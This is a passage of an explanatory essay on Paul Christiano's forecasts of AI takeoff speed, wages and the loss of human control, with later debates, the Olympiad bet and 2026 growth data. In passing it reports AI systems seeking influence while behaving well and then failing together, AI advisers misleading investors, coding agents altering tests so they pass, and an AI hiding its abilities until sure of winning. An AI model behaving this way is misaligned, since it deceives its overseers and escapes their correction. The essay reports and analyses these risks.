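Christiano had a different reason to doubt that taxes would work. He thought that machines as persuasive and sympathetic as people would probably win political representation in at least some countries, and that denying them any would take a surprisingly oppressive government. This is one of his weakest steps, because if machines could vote, an owner could win an election by making more of them. Everyone else therefore has a strong reason to deny machines the vote, especially people who have lost their wages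 and depend on redistribution. But owners may not need those votes to avoid taxes if they can move their wealth abroad.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disagreed with the essay about both the disappearing labor share and the tax, and complained that it mixed together many separate questions. One was how fast equipment wears out. If wear cuts a 50% return to 20%, the patient owner in the illustration needs about 53 years to reach parity instead of 25.

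In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to the essay. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he found it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays as it is. He also pointed out that people found other valuable work when farming needed fewer workers. That example does not answer Christiano, who assumed that machines could do the new work too. Thompson's objection about property is more serious, because owners keep their share only if somebody enforces their rights against machines that may be far more capable than the police.

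The model also depends on machines keeping the values they start with, which Christiano thought owners could "probably, eventually" arrange. If machines' values drift as they learn, shares of influence will drift too, and nothing locks in. If the values are stable but owners choose them badly, control still locks in, but for aims that nobody wanted. Christiano found this possibility the most troubling. He considered the argument plausible but "very far from certain", and warned that the world might end in a "whimper", without any single catastrophe.

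### PepsiCo without people

That worry became the third of his "Three impacts". Christiano observed that most of what shapes the future, such as asteroids and drifting continents, has no aim. People are the main exception, which made him hopeful because a future that people steer should turn out roughly as they want. Companies already have aims of their own to a small degree, but he thought it would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about, because it consists of people working on behalf of other people.

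Automation could change this. A company run by machines might pursue profit because profit is useful to society, and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. Human managers could try to stay in charge with the help of ever better assistants, but Christiano asked readers to imagine some of the world's 7 billion people supervising the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers. Even if everyone became a manager, each would oversee the equivalent of a thousand workers. He also expected most people not to care much whether the machines that held resources shared their long-term values.

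Christiano developed the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is better at pursuing what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they actually want, such as less crime. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own the shares, but their AI advisers would mislead them about what their money was achieving. This undermines an assumption of the 2014 model, in which owning resources and controlling them were the same thing. The second half of the essay describes AI systems that learn to seek influence, behave well while that helps them gain it, and then all fail together in a crisis, which is a more abrupt ending than anything in the 2014 posts.

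Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. When machines can fill those roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, much as PepsiCo in Christiano's example escapes human control once it no longer consists of humans. Laws and habits may protect people more than this argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions. However, workers have a reason to protect retired people because they expect to retire themselves, and machines would have no such reason to protect humans.

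AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, provide some evidence on the measurement problem. Coding agents sometimes alter the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program, so they meet the target without achieving its purpose. This doesn't show that they have lasting goals of their own, and in 2026 people still own most of the computers, accounts and money that agents use, and can take them away. A company whose agents chose its investments and hired other agents, with nobody able to overrule them, would be much closer to what Christiano had in mind.

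## How did the forecast change on The Sideways View, and what has growth done since?

In August 2014 Christiano called a sudden jump unlikely, in a single sentence. He returned to the historical growth trend in 2017 with *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on his new blog, The Sideways View. Christiano (2018) devoted a full essay on the same blog, *Takeoff speeds*, to the possibility of a sudden jump, and argued that AI would transform the world economy in steps that people could see coming. He now described AI as "another, faster step" in the historical growth trend, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* later used his description to define a continuous takeoff.

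### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and to double over eight years before it first doubled in two. Doubling in eight, four, two and one years takes steady annual growth of about 9%, 19%, 41% and 100%. In 2014 he had not said how large a "discrete jump" would be, so nobody could have checked whether one had happened.

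A slow takeoff is still very quick. On the growth trend that Christiano used in 2014, each doubling of output takes about 0.63 times as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of 2.5 years, 1.6 years and one year. The one-year doubling starts only about eight years after the four-year doubling starts. Growth could also be uneven within the four years. Annual rates of 3%, 5%, 20% and 55% would double output, and the first two years would look fairly ordinary.

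Christiano also thought that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. In a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%, because weaker AI systems matter little. In a slow one, weaker systems have already changed the world by the time anyone builds a very powerful one. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the largest effects also come later, measured from today. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone, without ever reaching 3,000%.

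Christiano still expected a broad acceleration across the economy instead of a leap by one project, which was the core of his 2014 view. The tenfold rise in growth that he forecast then falls between his two new thresholds. He left wages out of the argument, and he returned to the loss of human control in a separate essay in 2019. He also became more explicit about his doubts, giving a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

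### Three arguments for a sudden jump

Christiano spent most of the essay answering arguments for a fast takeoff. One argument is that chimpanzee brains are similar to human brains, yet only humans have built reactors and spacecraft, so a small improvement to an AI might also bring an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, and that small changes can make a huge difference to something nobody has been trying to improve. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early.

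Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either, but for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could still build reactors. At least one small design change therefore brings much more general ability at once, and AI developers might come across another. Christiano's reply makes the chimpanzee a poor guide to how AI will usually progress, but it doesn't rule out such a discovery.

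The Astral Codex Ten post converted the chimpanzee comparison into a timescale for AI. Humans and chimpanzees are about seven million years apart, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling. The blogger called this comparison "very unlikely and forced" and gave the chimpanzee example little weight.

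Another argument is that AI will improve itself. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 the reaction keeps growing. In this analogy, a tiny improvement in the AI can make the difference between almost no effect and explosive growth.

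Christiano thought people and machines would share the work for some time. At some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive, and the next two doublings might take six months and then three, much as in his 2014 story. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason for that to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. The Astral Codex Ten post supported his view because laboratories already divide research between interns and professors, so an AI that can do two thirds of the job should be useful too. Yudkowsky's chain reaction is a better model if the process needs the last third to keep going.

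The third argument is that the jump comes when people leave a process completely. If machines do 99% of a job almost instantly, the people doing the last 1% hold up the whole job, and removing them should greatly increase output. Christiano replied that by then the people would be adding only a little.

Suppose machines produce a design in a day and an engineer takes nine days to check it. The firm finishes one design every ten days. If a machine could check a design in one day, the firm would finish five in that time, so it gains by replacing the engineer as soon as a machine-checked design is worth more than a fifth as much as an engineer-checked one. The value of the firm's output hardly changes at the switch, then rises as machine checking improves. This gradual change depends on less reliable designs having some value. If they are worthless, or the law requires an engineer's signature,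 the engineer stays much longer, and output can jump when the machine becomes good enough or the rule changes. Yudkowsky considered the argument irrelevant to his view and said Christiano's reply poorly described how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go.

### Would growth rise in time?

Yudkowsky also doubted that useful AI would raise output much before the end of the world. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, and he expected the same obstacles to keep AI from building houses or driving cars. He added that a dangerous AI might hide what it could do until it was sure of winning. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

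Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that output was the wrong thing to measure because the point that matters, when people lose their ability to change the outcome, could come while growth still looks normal. He also argued that anyone who expects powerful AI soon should doubt that a four-year doubling will come first.

The arithmetic supports him, since a four-year doubling that starts in January 2027 would not end until December 2030. The four years could include slow ones that have already passed, but a doubling over 2025 to 2028 would require growth of about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Christiano partly conceded the point in 2021, when he said that if AI had transformed everything by 2025, some of his assumptions would have failed and he would not have much confidence in the prediction.

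Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected the next few years to look fairly normal. Christiano expected investment in AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano also thought it "very likely" that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. In 2022, in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a probability above 25% to four consecutive years of automation-driven growth above 10% before 2045. Four years at 10% would raise output by 46%, well short of what his definition of a slow takeoff requires.

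Like Christiano, forecasters on the site Metaculus thought a four-year doubling would probably come first. In 2022 they put the probability at 69%, down about four points after the debate.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. He raised this after looking at past papers, partly because four correct solutions had been enough for gold in some years. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final terms:

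| Forecast for the 2022–2025 Olympiads | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold, under the contest's time limits | 8% | 16% |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast |

The hardest problem was normally number 6. Christiano would use number 3 instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra.

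AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who said that the company's model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison noted that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. Christiano confirmed the outcome for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet.

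Yudkowsky therefore made the better forecast, although he too thought gold unlikely. Christiano's 4% forecast, about the hardest problem, did better. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Christiano had said in advance that gold might lead him to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change implies that he thought gold was more than twice as likely if a fast takeoff was coming than if one wasn't. If he made that change, he then gave a slow takeoff no better than even odds.

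This may be too large a change. Christiano had warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* went further, arguing that the five problems the systems solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, so the medal mostly reflected better reliability. The sixth was so hard that missing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The following year's Olympiad was more informative. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored full marks.

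### Ability, investment and output in 2026

AI has since improved much faster than the economy has grown. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation test AI systems, Fortune and Tom's Hardware have reported what the largest technology companies spend, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates world growth.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rising by about 14 points a year from September 2024 | 174 in November 2026, above the trend |
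| Best score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup | Under 1% in March 2026 | 79% in November 2026 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $410 billion in 2025 | Up to $740 billion planned for 2026 |
| Growth of world output | 3.5% in 2025 | 3.1% in 2026 |

Whether ability has risen smoothly depends on the measure. The index, which combines many tests, has risen fairly steadily, while ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to mostly solved in eight months. Progress in mathematics was even more abrupt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

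The writer Gwern Branwen had raised this problem in the comments on the 2021 debate. The language model GPT-3 continued a smooth trend in predicting text, but nobody could have used that trend to predict which new abilities would appear, or when. Yudkowsky agreed and suspected that people could always find some smooth curve afterwards. Christiano offered to forecast whatever measure Yudkowsky cared about, including revenue and jobs. The offer was fair, but the theorem count still doesn't look gradual.

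Investment has been closer to what Christiano expected. By Bloomberg's count, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by October 2026, though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. But he was wrong about who would profit. In 2021 he predicted that competition would erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than those of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had suggested for comparison. This supports Yudkowsky's point that one company can stay well ahead in a crowded industry.

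World output shows no acceleration. At the IMF's growth rates it doubles every 20 to 23 years, and growth slowed between 2025 and 2026. Part of the reason is that the four companies' extra spending in 2026 is only about 0.3% of world output. Even if their spending kept rising by 80% a year, it would take almost five years to reach a tenth of today's world output. Many businesses have also barely started using AI. Fortune, citing Census Bureau surveys, reported in December 2026 that only a quarter of US businesses use it.

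So far, AI's abilities have advanced much more than economic output, with investment somewhere in between. This counts against Christiano's picture of a world that weaker AI has already transformed, because machines that can settle famous open problems are more than modest tools, yet world growth is about what it was before they existed. His definition can still be satisfied if a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling.

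Yudkowsky had also expected prototypes to be far more advanced than anything on sale. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models much more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt those models can be released safely. If companies don't release their best systems, economic output will be an even worse measure of what AI can do.

### Calls to slow down

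In 2014 Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would coordinate to prevent fast growth. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

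Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

These are proposals, and even if governments adopted them, they would delay fast growth more than prevent it. A 90-day wait would stretch a company's nine-month model generation to twelve months, slowing progress by a quarter. Christiano's forecast therefore still stands, but his reasoning looks weaker. He expected the benefits of growth to outweigh the wish for restraint, but in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Some people who stand to gain enormously from faster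 progress are also asking for limits.

A delay could also make a takeoff more sudden. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. The improvements they had held back would all arrive together. A wait of 60 to 90 days is probably too short for many improvements to accumulate, but a ban lasting several years could create the kind of jump he otherwise thought unlikely.
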